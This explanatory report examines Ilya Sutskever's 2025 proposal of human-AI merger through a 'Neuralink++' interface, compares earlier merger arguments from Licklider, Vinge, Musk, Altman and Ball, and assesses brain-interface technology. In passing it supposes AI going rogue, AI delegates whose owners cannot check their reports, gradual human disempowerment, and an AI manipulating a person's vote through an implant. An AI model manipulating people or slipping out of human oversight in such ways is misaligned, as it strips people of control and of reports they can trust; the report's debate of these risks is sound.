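# Ilya Sutskever on human-AI merger as a long-run equilibrium

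## What did Sutskever say, and what problem was he trying to solve?

Merger with artificial intelligence means joining a person's brain to an AI so closely that the two think and act as one system. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had proposed it years before the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever raised it in November 2025, in a podcast interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever's reason differed slightly from theirs. He suggested that people may have to become part-AI to keep taking part in a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He said twice that he did not like this answer.

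Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the current wave of AI. Sutskever also co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. That June he started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and he now leads it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the company had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing a notable model or research paper.

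Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both; Musk's company Neuralink makes one. "Neuralink++" was Sutskever's offhand name for a hypothetical interface, far beyond any of today's, that could pass an AI's full understanding to a person. He described superintelligence as something closer to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" than a finished mind that already knows every job. It would be ignorant at first but able to learn any trade very fast.

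### The passage

The idea of merger came up near the end of a longer exchange about what AI companies should try to build. Sutskever first proposed an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thought this might be easier to make than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, trillions of them, so this looked like a poor criterion for anyone who wanted people to keep control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best one. He added that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would be "materially helpful", though he was not sure how to do it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders have since called for agreed limits too. Sutskever did not connect the cap to merger, which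 he raised a few minutes later.

Patel then asked what it would look like for AI to go well, and how anyone could protect an equilibrium against misaligned systems and bad actors when there are many enormous AIs. Patel thus introduced the word "equilibrium" in a question about security. Sutskever used it to answer a somewhat different question, which was what arrangement between people and powerful AI could last once governments and institutions have changed. By a "long-run equilibrium" he roughly means such a lasting arrangement, not a technical concept from game theory or any other field.

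Sutskever's answer runs from 1:07:58 to 1:10:47 in the recording. He began by saying that if the first several very powerful systems care for humanity, or for sentient life, he could see things going well "at least for quite some time". He stressed that somebody still has to achieve this. In his account, merger would come after alignment has worked, at least in the first systems, so it is not a substitute for alignment.

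Sutskever then turned to the long run. In the short term, he said, there could be a universal high income and everyone would do well. He seems to have meant payments generous enough that nobody has to work. But he said political structures change and have "a shelf life", functioning for a time and then ceasing to function. He did not explain the danger further. Presumably he was thinking of people who live on a payment and supply nothing that anyone needs, and so have little to bargain with when the government that pays them is replaced.

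One approach, Sutskever went on, would be for every person to have an AI that does their bidding, which this report calls an AI delegate. He thought this would be a good arrangement if people could keep it going indefinitely. In his example, the delegate makes money for its owner, presses their case in politics, and writes "a little report" on what it has done. The owner says, "Great, keep it up," but is by then "no longer a participant", which Sutskever called "a precarious place to be in".

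The problem arises even though the delegate in this story is good at its job, tells the truth and does what its owner wants. A client with an excellent lawyer also relies on someone with more expertise, but the client can read the contract, pay for a second opinion and, with some effort, follow the case. When the delegate is far cleverer than any human, the owner has only the delegate's own report to go on. The owner can still tell it to stop, but would have trouble knowing when to do so.

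There are two problems with this arrangement, and Sutskever did not separate them. "Precarious" suggests a worry about safety, because people who no longer follow events cannot tell when the arrangement has begun to work against them. "Participant" suggests that dropping out is a loss in itself, even if the owner is comfortable and the machine is faithful. A remedy could address only one of these problems. Better auditing of delegates, for instance, would make owners safer without making them participants.

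As a remedy, Sutskever suggested that people become part-AI "with some kind of Neuralink++". The interface would transmit the AI's understanding "wholesale", so the person would understand whatever the AI understands and be fully involved in any situation it is in. They would not need to read the AI's reports because they would already know what it knows.

Sutskever's two hedges expressed distaste for merger, not doubt that it would work. Before giving the answer he said, "I don't like this answer, but it needs to be considered." Before naming the interface he said, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution." He never said what he disliked about it. He then made his strongest claim, calling merger "the answer" rather than "a solution": "I think this is the answer to the equilibrium." He gave no date or probability, and did not say that anyone should start building such a device. His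 remarks were a few sentences of speculation, and he sounded surer of the logic than of wanting the result.

Patel did not question any of this, or ask who would get the interface or whether the human or the AI would be in charge. He wondered instead whether the influence of ancient emotions on modern behaviour counts as a success of alignment, since the brainstem sets goals that the much cleverer cortex works out how to meet. A merged person would have to be something like this, with a simple part steering a clever one, but neither man drew the comparison. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day as the interview, covers his "seat-of-the-pants" theorising at length but does not mention merger.

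### The argument and its missing premises

Sutskever was thinking aloud and did not number his steps. Put in order, his remarks come to something like this:

1. If the first very powerful AIs care for sentient life, things go well for a good while.
2. During that time a universal high income can keep everyone comfortable, but it depends on political arrangements, and those do not last.
3. A personal AI delegate could look after each person's interests, but its owner would stop being a participant.
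4. People who are not participants are in a precarious position.
5. An interface that passed on the AI's understanding whole would put the person back inside the AI's situation.
6. So people who become part-AI remain participants, and an arrangement between such people and powerful AI can last.

The conclusion needs at least five premises beyond the first five steps, and Sutskever stated none of them.

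First, someone has to be able to build the interface. Today's implants mostly read intended movements or speech out of the brain. Sutskever's interface would have to send something very different into it, such as an AI's understanding of a trade negotiation. The "++" in his "Neuralink++" stands for all the progress needed to get there.

Sutskever's proposal also assumes that understanding brings influence. He reasoned that a person who understands what the AI understands is therefore fully involved. But a person can understand a decision without having any say in it, just as a spectator at a trial can follow the case as well as a juror but has no vote. If the AI half of a merged pair made the decisions and the human half understood each one instantly and completely, the person would be far better informed but have no more influence than before. Of the five premises, this one probably matters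 most, because it would remain in doubt even if engineers built exactly the device he imagined.

Sutskever expected several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time, perhaps running on continent-sized clusters. Merger would not remove these AIs, so his conclusion holds only if they do not outcompete merged people. If a human brain makes the pair slower or more expensive than an AI working alone, companies and governments have a reason to prefer the AI, and the merged person is left out again. A capability cap might ease this problem, but unfortunately he did not connect it to merger.

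The merged person must also be the same person as before, because Sutskever said "we" would understand. If the AI does nearly all of the thinking in the new system, it is at least open to question whether the original human is still a participant or has been replaced by a successor with the same name and memories.

Nearly everyone would also have to be able and willing to join, because Sutskever wanted a stable arrangement for a whole society. If most people decline the implant or cannot afford it, they will still be reading reports from their delegates, but in a world that also includes merged people. Two years earlier, Sutskever had been unsure that most people would want it.

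### From a personal choice to a social remedy

In October 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever talked about merger to *MIT Technology Review*. Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023) quotes him as saying in that conversation, "Many people will choose to become part AI." He thought only the most daring would try it at first, and added, "Maybe others will follow. Or not." He presented this as a possibility that might seem crazy now but would not in future, and said he might be among the first to do it. At the time he and his colleague Jan Leike were setting up a team to work on aligning superintelligence, and in Business Today's account merger might happen once people have dealt with the danger of AI going rogue. In 2025 he again put alignment first and merger afterwards.

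He had explained his reasons in more detail in a previous interview with Patel, in 2023. Patel asked whether he would be satisfied living in "an AI retirement home" after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Sutskever first talked about meaning. He said an AGI could help people see the world more correctly, a bit like talking to the best meditation teacher in history. But the world would also change so much that people would find it hard to understand what was happening or how to contribute. Some would choose to become part AI, to expand their minds and help solve the hardest problems society would face by then. He called the prospect of doing so himself "very tempting."

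So the social side of the idea was already there in 2023, as was the problem merger was supposed to solve, that people would lose track of events. Even the remark about change being the only constant, which he credited to the Buddhists in 2025, appears in the earlier interview. But merger mattered more to his argument two years later. In 2023 it was a choice for the adventurous, who might do some public good with it, and everybody else would be all right without it. He told Patel that he hoped for a world where people stay free to make their own mistakes, with the AGI as a kind of safety net. He said he would find it unexciting if the government ran society as the AGI recommended. By 2025 he no longer trusted the safety net to last, at least in the form of a universal income, and he thought people in general might have to become part-AI to keep a role in events. His tone changed too, which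 seems natural, since merger can be more tempting as an option than as a requirement.

Sutskever does not appear to have discussed human-AI merger again in 2026. In July, SiliconANGLE quoted him on a deal with the chip-maker Nvidia, but his remarks were about research that is ready to scale up and the computers needed for it. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described him as silent while one of his investors talked about the company's first product. The November 2025 passage remains his fullest statement of the idea.

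### The same worry without the remedy

Many people share Sutskever's worry without seeing brain interfaces as the answer. Ruxandra Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026) opens with an employee of a large AI lab who told her that people would end up permanently under the rule of a hopefully benevolent AI. He said he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrives. Like Sutskever, he builds AI and foresees an ending he does not like, but his ending is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's, because people permanently give up control. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco, where this outcome is called "handover", regard it as one of the better ones.

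Teslo's objection to handover is close to Sutskever's complaint about the delegate, but it concerns all of humanity rather than one person. People would live as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that they no longer direct. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She takes the blogger Scott Alexander to favour a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was fully aligned. She wants people well beyond San Francisco to debate soon what they want from these machines, while they still have some authority over them. In his passage, Sutskever takes the machines as given and considers how people could fit themselves in afterwards.

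*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025), published ten months before Sutskever's interview, gives the most developed account of the problem. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well in large part because they needed people to run. A government that depends on taxes from wages has to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason to do so if it depended on taxes from AI companies instead. People have also been able to use one system to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies, but this becomes harder if AI displaces people in every system at once. People could lose their influence in this way without any AI seizing power or even wanting to.

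This argument casts doubt on a universal high income, because the payments would have to continue after the practical reason for making them had gone. Kulveit and colleagues thus supply a mechanism that is missing from Sutskever's line about shelf life. However, they think people lose influence because nobody needs their work any more, whereas he thinks people drop out because they can no longer follow what their AIs are doing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even a person who understood an AI's thinking perfectly would be dispensable, unless they contributed something that the AI could not do as well alone. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much AI systems acquire. They also want researchers to develop AI delegates that can represent people faithfully and keep up with faster competitors, an arrangement that Sutskever had considered and found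 precarious.

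## Who proposed merging with AI before, and why?

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that before many years had passed "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He meant coupling through shared computers, larger memories, better programming languages and better input and output equipment, not through implants.

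Licklider's reason was practical. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, converted figures into comparable form and plotted graphs. Once he had the graphs, the answer was obvious. He thought a computer could do this work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results, "at least in the early years".

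Licklider added that qualification because he did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that in the distant future machines alone would do most of the thinking. Before that there would be a "fairly long interim", perhaps 10 years and perhaps 500, which he expected to be the most creative period in human history. Sutskever takes nearly the opposite view, that merger is the arrangement that lasts after others have failed. If Licklider was right, the human in a merged pair would eventually only slow the machine down.

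In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought people might reach it by building AI or by "intelligence amplification", raising their own abilities through networks and interfaces. He thought amplification would be much easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Most of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought a direct link to the brain could help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. But he expected adding a fast new channel to the brain to be far harder, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

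Vinge had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, since it lets people take part in what is coming, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been much more optimistic about merging. He has forecast for years that tiny devices in the brain will connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and he now advises a brain-interface company. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he responds to the question of whether people can and should merge with AI by saying that they made it themselves ("It did not come from Mars") and that it is "a way of us expanding who we are". He sees merger as a continuation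 of what humans have always done, with no emergency needed to justify it. But counting AI as already part of us seems to settle by definition whether people remain participants, since nobody could then drop out, not even the owner of Sutskever's AI delegate.

### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. The blogger Tim Urban explained Musk's reasons in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, quoting him at length. Musk expected AI to far surpass people and had given up on persuading anyone to stop developing it. He feared that a small group would monopolise it or that it would go rogue. In Urban's account, OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman had helped to found, was meant to address the first danger by spreading the technology widely, and Neuralink was meant to address the second.

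Musk argued that people already have a digital layer. The brain has a limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and a cortex, which does most of the thinking. Phones and computers add a "tertiary layer". He saw the problem as low bandwidth, meaning that information passes too slowly between the layers, especially when people send it out, which on a phone means "moving two thumbs very slowly". Musk said that with such a slow link, the AI is "just going to go by itself". With a fast enough link, it would feel like part of the person and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

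Musk expected merging with AI to keep people relevant and give them control over it. He said people who did not merge would be "effectively useless or like a pet", perhaps a house cat, though he added that a house cat was a good outcome. He also thought that an AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them, and that if it were linked to the will of a great many people, it would bring about what they wanted. He pictured billions of human-AI pairs deciding the future together, with power spread so widely that no single pair could easily do harm on a large scale. He did not want superintelligence to arrive long before the interface needed to merge with it.

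Urban doubted the first benefit because even an interface to the whole brain would leave a vast gap between a person's thinking speed and a computer's. Musk granted that more bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". Teslarati quotes him comparing typing, at 10 bits per second, with a computer's trillion bits per second. A link a thousand times faster than typing would still be a hundred million times slower than the computer, even if the brain could make use of it.

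The claim about control is weaker still. Musk did not explain why a fast connection would lead an AI to adopt a person's goals, when the person could just as well adopt the AI's. Urban warned in the same essay that a hacker could use such an interface to change someone's vote without their knowing, and the AI at the other end would have much the same access. In the remarks Teslarati quotes, Musk said only that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

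Musk has kept this aim since then, although Neuralink's current work is medical. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reported that Musk still described closer symbiosis with AI through faster communication as the company's long-term goal. His claims grew larger in 2026. In May, he spoke by video to a summit in Israel, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported that healthy people could have the implants by 2030. In June, The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported that he promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" one day, along with speech, sight and walking for people who have lost them.

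In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities could be using Neuralink's brain interface in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, if regulators approved it and it worked well in disabled patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* predicted that this would not happen, and so far it has been right.

According to Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026), Neuralink has connected a human brain to Grok, Musk's AI model. Whether this is the start of merger depends largely on the kind of connection. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, Vance writes of AI "fused right into" the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. But by Vance's description, the implant reads signals from the part of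 the brain that controls movement, which lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking. He can use an AI that way, as other people do with a keyboard. This is a very large gain for Arbaugh, who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but he and the AI remain separate.

### Altman's two species and Ball's thousand employees

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wanted merger mainly to keep the peace. He reasoned in *The Merge* (2017) that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about one another. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

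He thought the merge could take different forms. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or they could all become very close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had begun some years before, because people already took direction from their phones and social media feeds already determined how they felt. He did not think anyone could stop it, and he wanted the whole world to start coordinating.

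These examples do not support his argument very well. The feeds he describes were steering their users, and he admits he had become addicted to the internet and had to work to resist it. If that was an early stage of the merge, the machines did not yet care about their human teammates. A person and a chatbot may also want different things, however close their friendship. Neither phones nor chatbots amount to merger in Sutskever's sense.

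By 2026 Altman was describing OpenAI's goal differently. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes his statement of 1 May that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres takes this as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs, and finds it hard to reconcile with Altman's 2017 essay. Augmenting people is broadly consistent with the essay, and Altman has since co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. The promise not to build entities is harder to reconcile, because in 2017 he treated superhuman AI as certain unless people destroyed themselves first, and saw merger as a way to avoid fighting it. If developers can choose to build tools instead, there is no second species to fight, and people don't need to merge with AI to avoid that conflict.

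Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, discussed Altman's essay in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024). He expected everyone to have an expert AI assistant soon, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. These AI systems would work for their owners but might deal with one another in ways that nobody followed in detail. This is close to Sutskever's picture of the delegate, and Ball proposed a similar remedy. He thought that hard limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. Instead he argued for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", since augmenting the brain was probably the only way for people to keep up.

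Ball concentrated on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. These signals are crude, but AI is good at finding meaning in them. He imagined a system that could take a half-formed idea for an essay from someone's mind and write the piece in seconds. It might also draw on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot easily write down. This would help with a gap in Sutskever's argument by giving the human something to contribute that an AI might lack on its own, but only as long as AI systems could not pick up the same know-how by themselves.

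Ball wanted each person to decide whether and how to merge. He worried most that opting out might not be possible in practice, and he doubted that markets alone would protect the choice. Sutskever's equilibrium requires nearly everyone to merge, so it would put even more pressure on people who don't want to.

### Making people smarter first

Merging with AI is different from making humans more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence, though the two are easily confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, favours the second. In 2023 he said that a sane world would shut down the development of powerful AI, perhaps with an exception for systems trained only on biology, and work on enhancing human intelligence. He did not believe that anyone would solve alignment within a few years, but he hoped that smarter people might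 solve it.

He argued for starting with people because many already have the traits one would want in a more powerful mind, such as kindness, though he still expected pitfalls. The methods he mentioned include neurofeedback, in which people watch readings of their own brain activity and learn to change it, and scanning a brain to run it as a computer simulation. He doubted there would be time for genetic engineering, and he regarded all of these as long shots.

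The enhanced people in this plan are not joined to an AI, and ideally no superintelligence exists yet. Sutskever would build the aligned AI first and change people afterwards. Musk wanted the interface early, partly because he hoped it would help with alignment. These plans are easy to confuse because the same implant might serve any of them, and Vinge's "intelligence amplification" covers both enhancement and merger. If enhancement fails, Yudkowsky would still want nobody to build the AI. In Sutskever's plan the AI is already running by the time the interface is tried, so if the interface fails, people go on reading the AI's reports.

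### Which of these reasons does Sutskever share?

| Reason for merging | Who gave it | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with AI | Musk, Ball | In part: he wants people to understand what AI understands, but says nothing about competing with it |
| Avoiding conflict with AI | Altman, Musk | No: he supposes that the first powerful AIs already care for people |
| Steering AI's goals | Musk | No: alignment comes before merger |
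| Expanding the mind | Licklider, Kurzweil | In 2023, but not in 2025 |
| Remaining a participant | Vinge, Musk, Ball | Yes: this is his main reason in 2025 |

Avoiding conflict and steering AI's goals are reasons to merge only if AI might otherwise work against people. Both reasons become much weaker once alignment succeeds, so a critic of Musk or Altman could fairly reply that researchers should work on alignment directly instead of merging people with AI. That reply does not apply to Sutskever, who assumes alignment has worked and still sees a problem with the resulting world.

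Sutskever was not the first to want people to stay involved. Vinge valued amplification for this reason in 1993, and Musk intended his billions of human-AI pairs to make decisions, not merely enjoy the results. But Musk and Sutskever viewed a comfortable life on the sidelines differently. Musk thought that living like a house cat, well fed and safe but unaware of what its owners are doing, would be a good outcome, at least compared with the alternatives he feared. Sutskever considered a person in roughly the same position, whose AI delegate sends home good news, and called that position precarious.

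## Could an interface pass an AI's understanding to a person?

Engineers can already read some intentions from the brain, such as where a paralysed person wants a cursor to go. They can also produce simple sensations, such as a touch on a fingertip, by stimulating it. Sutskever's interface would have to pass an AI's understanding to a person, and progress on reading intentions and producing sensations would not obviously make that possible.

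### Reading intentions

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine, flexible threads. To implant it in Noland Arbaugh, Vance writes, a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement.

The implant detects spikes and sends the data wirelessly to a computer. To calibrate the software, the patient tries to make particular movements, and the software learns which pattern of spikes goes with each. It can then translate spikes into cursor movements. The patient watches the cursor and corrects it, so the patient and the software adapt to each other.

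Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Picking the right square on a grid of 900 conveys nearly 10 bits. People without disabilities manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh had reached 9.51 by July 2024 with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes active. In the second patient, 39 per cent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. These implants therefore recorded from fewer channels than advertised, but about 150 working electrodes seem to be enough to match a mouse.

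Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators then allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The company has not said how many people will take part. According to the website Live in the Future, Neuralink's text-entry speed is 40 words a minute and the target of its speech trial is 140, about the speed of conversation.

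University groups have published the strongest speech results. Their software turns activity in the speech areas of the motor cortex into probable sounds, and a language model then picks the most likely words. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Their patient, who had 256 electrodes, was a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. In 2025 the same laboratory turned his attempts to speak into a synthetic voice with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words, compared with 4 per cent when he spoke unaided.

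He was trying to move his mouth. Inner speech is harder to decode because the person only imagines the words. Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that they could decode imagined sentences in four people with severe paralysis with up to 74 per cent accuracy, again from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Their system could also pick up some words they had not asked anyone to imagine, such as numbers when participants counted silently, so they tried an imagined password that switches the decoding on.

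This leakage bears on what "reading a thought" means. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word may be active in the brain when it is only one of several candidates, or when the person is suppressing it. A computer may decode that word correctly, but the person has not said it until they select and confirm it. A better implant does not necessarily make that step faster.

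### Writing sensations

Electrodes can also pass a small current into the brain and make nearby neurons fire. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues described two people with spinal-cord injuries who had electrodes in the area of the cortex that handles touch. By sending current through several electrodes in patterns, the researchers made them feel edges, curves and movement across the skin of a hand they could not feel normally. In a 2021 experiment that Jiang cites, artificial touch roughly halved the time a paralysed man needed to move objects with a robotic arm, from about 21 seconds to 10.

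The best recent results in artificial sight come from a device in the eye. In October 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a 378-pixel chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in infrared light. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could see meaningfully better. The chip replaces only the dead light-sensing cells, and the patient's own visual system processes the signals, so nobody had to work out how the brain represents a face or a word.

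A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues came somewhat closer to writing content into the brain. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while eight epilepsy patients memorised images. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's own successful attempts, and memory improved by about a third. But the stimulation strengthened memories the patients were already forming and added no new facts, whereas an AI's view of a trade negotiation would contain a great many new facts and the relations between them.

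### Merge Labs

Every wire displaces some brain tissue, and an electrode picks up only the neurons near it. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to reach far more neurons with ultrasound. Its other founders include Alex Blania, who runs Altman's identity-verification project World, and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor whose laboratory developed much of the early technology. When Merge Labs launched in January 2026, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported that the company had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others.

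Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons. Ordinary functional ultrasound measures the extra blood that flows to active areas, not the neurons' spikes. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the resulting lag at one to two seconds, which is a long time in a conversation. Systems that use ultrasound to both read and stimulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

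Merge hopes to avoid the problem by using proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity directly visible to ultrasound. It has not explained how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes that Merge would use gene therapy, and notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough and that a dose for one adult might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first device might sit under the skull, just outside the brain's protective membrane, and a later one might sit outside the head. In spring 2026, the tracking site BCI.INTEL listed the project as pre-clinical in *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, with no published human data.

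Other groups are working on alternatives to wires. The company Aleph announced in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that it had made a detailed three-dimensional image of a living person's brain through the intact skull, but the image shows blood vessels, not thoughts. In November, Neuralink received a patent on growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity and light would send signals to them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent doesn't mean that Neuralink has a working device. Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on controlling neurons with light, thought interfaces that use light instead of electricity would probably take a little time to build, according to Inside BCI's *Nobel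 laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026).

### From a thousand channels to 86 billion neurons

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 channels records exactly one, covering the whole brain would take an 84-million-fold increase, or about 26.3 doublings. At 7.4 years per doubling, that would take 195 years, until about 2221.

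The answer depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Anne Urai and colleagues updated the count in 2022 and found that the number of neurons recorded at once with electrodes was doubling about every 5.2 years. Neuralink said in 2025 that it aimed for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would mean doubling about every eight months.

| Starting channels | Target | Time per doubling | Doublings | Years |
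|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 86 billion neurons | 7.4 years | 26.3 | 195 |
| 400 (39% working) | 86 billion neurons | 7.4 years | 27.7 | 205 |
| 1,024 | 86 billion neurons | 5.2 years | 26.3 | 137 |
| 1,024 | 1 million neurons | 5.2 years | 9.9 | 52 |
| 1,024 | 86 billion neurons | 8 months (Neuralink's plan) | 26.3 | 18 |

The last row deserves little weight. Neuralink has implanted fewer patients than it planned. According to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, it carried out 3 of 11 planned implants in 2024 and 16 of 27 in 2025. Growth in the number of channels can also stop when there is no room for more wires.

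But 195 years could easily be an overestimate. An interface may not need to record every neuron, since neighbouring neurons carry overlapping information and Arbaugh matched the performance of a computer mouse with a tiny fraction of them. Aleph thinks ultrasound could record a million separate points across the brain, though each would average the activity of about 86,000 neurons. AI may also speed up the research and extract more information from poor signals, as OpenAI expects in *Investing in Merge Labs*.

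The estimate could also be too short. Stevenson and Kording counted laboratory recordings, many of them in animals, while a device for healthy people would have to work safely for decades. Their trend covers only recording from neurons, and Sutskever's interface would mostly have to send signals into the brain.

### Would more channels be enough?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech think the brain itself would be the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated how much information people process when they type, solve puzzles, play video games or memorise things, and repeatedly got about 10 bits per second. A good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder doesn't count, because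 it doesn't change the text.

They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes it used. He wants a faster link because thumbs are slow, but they conclude that he might as well use a telephone.

Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, reports in *Think Fast* that its implant transmits over 200 bits per second. The company got that figure by playing tones to sheep and decoding them from the animals' auditory cortex. This doesn't refute the claim above, because it measures how much the implant can carry, and a person would still have to think of 200 bits' worth of things to say every second.

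Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate itself in a *Nature Neuroscience* reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. They objected that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does to control the body, most of which people never consciously choose. Jiang's view is closer to Zheng and Meister's. He accepts that a skilled cube-solver's fingers do much fast, precise work, but says the estimate measures only the solver's decisions about which face to turn, of which there are a few a second. He expects better interfaces to bring substantial gains early on and much smaller ones later, as the speed at which people form and confirm intentions becomes the limit. But he notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. It is still an empirical question whether people have a faster stream of thought that their bodies can't express.

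For Sutskever, the flow of information from the AI to the person matters more. At 10 bits per second, a person would absorb about 7,200 words of English in an hour. If an AI delegate's reasoning about one negotiation ran to a million words, its owner would need about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to follow it. The delegate could shorten it, but then the owner would again be reading a little report. So "wholesale" transmission would have to bypass the slow, step-by-step thinking that Zheng and Meister measured. No experiment so far suggests that this can be done, though they have not shown that it is impossible.

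### Does meaning have a common format?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) why such an interface might not work. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, so the hard part is making sense of the data, not getting it in. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing higher-level ideas, shaped by its experiences, its genes and chance. Two economists may agree completely about tariffs and still store what they know in different patterns of neurons, so copying one's pattern into the other's brain would not copy the knowledge. An AI's internal format is presumably even more foreign to a human brain than another person's.

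Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so it would be of little use to someone with different hands. He leaves open whether the same is true of facts and concepts, which is the question that matters most for Sutskever.

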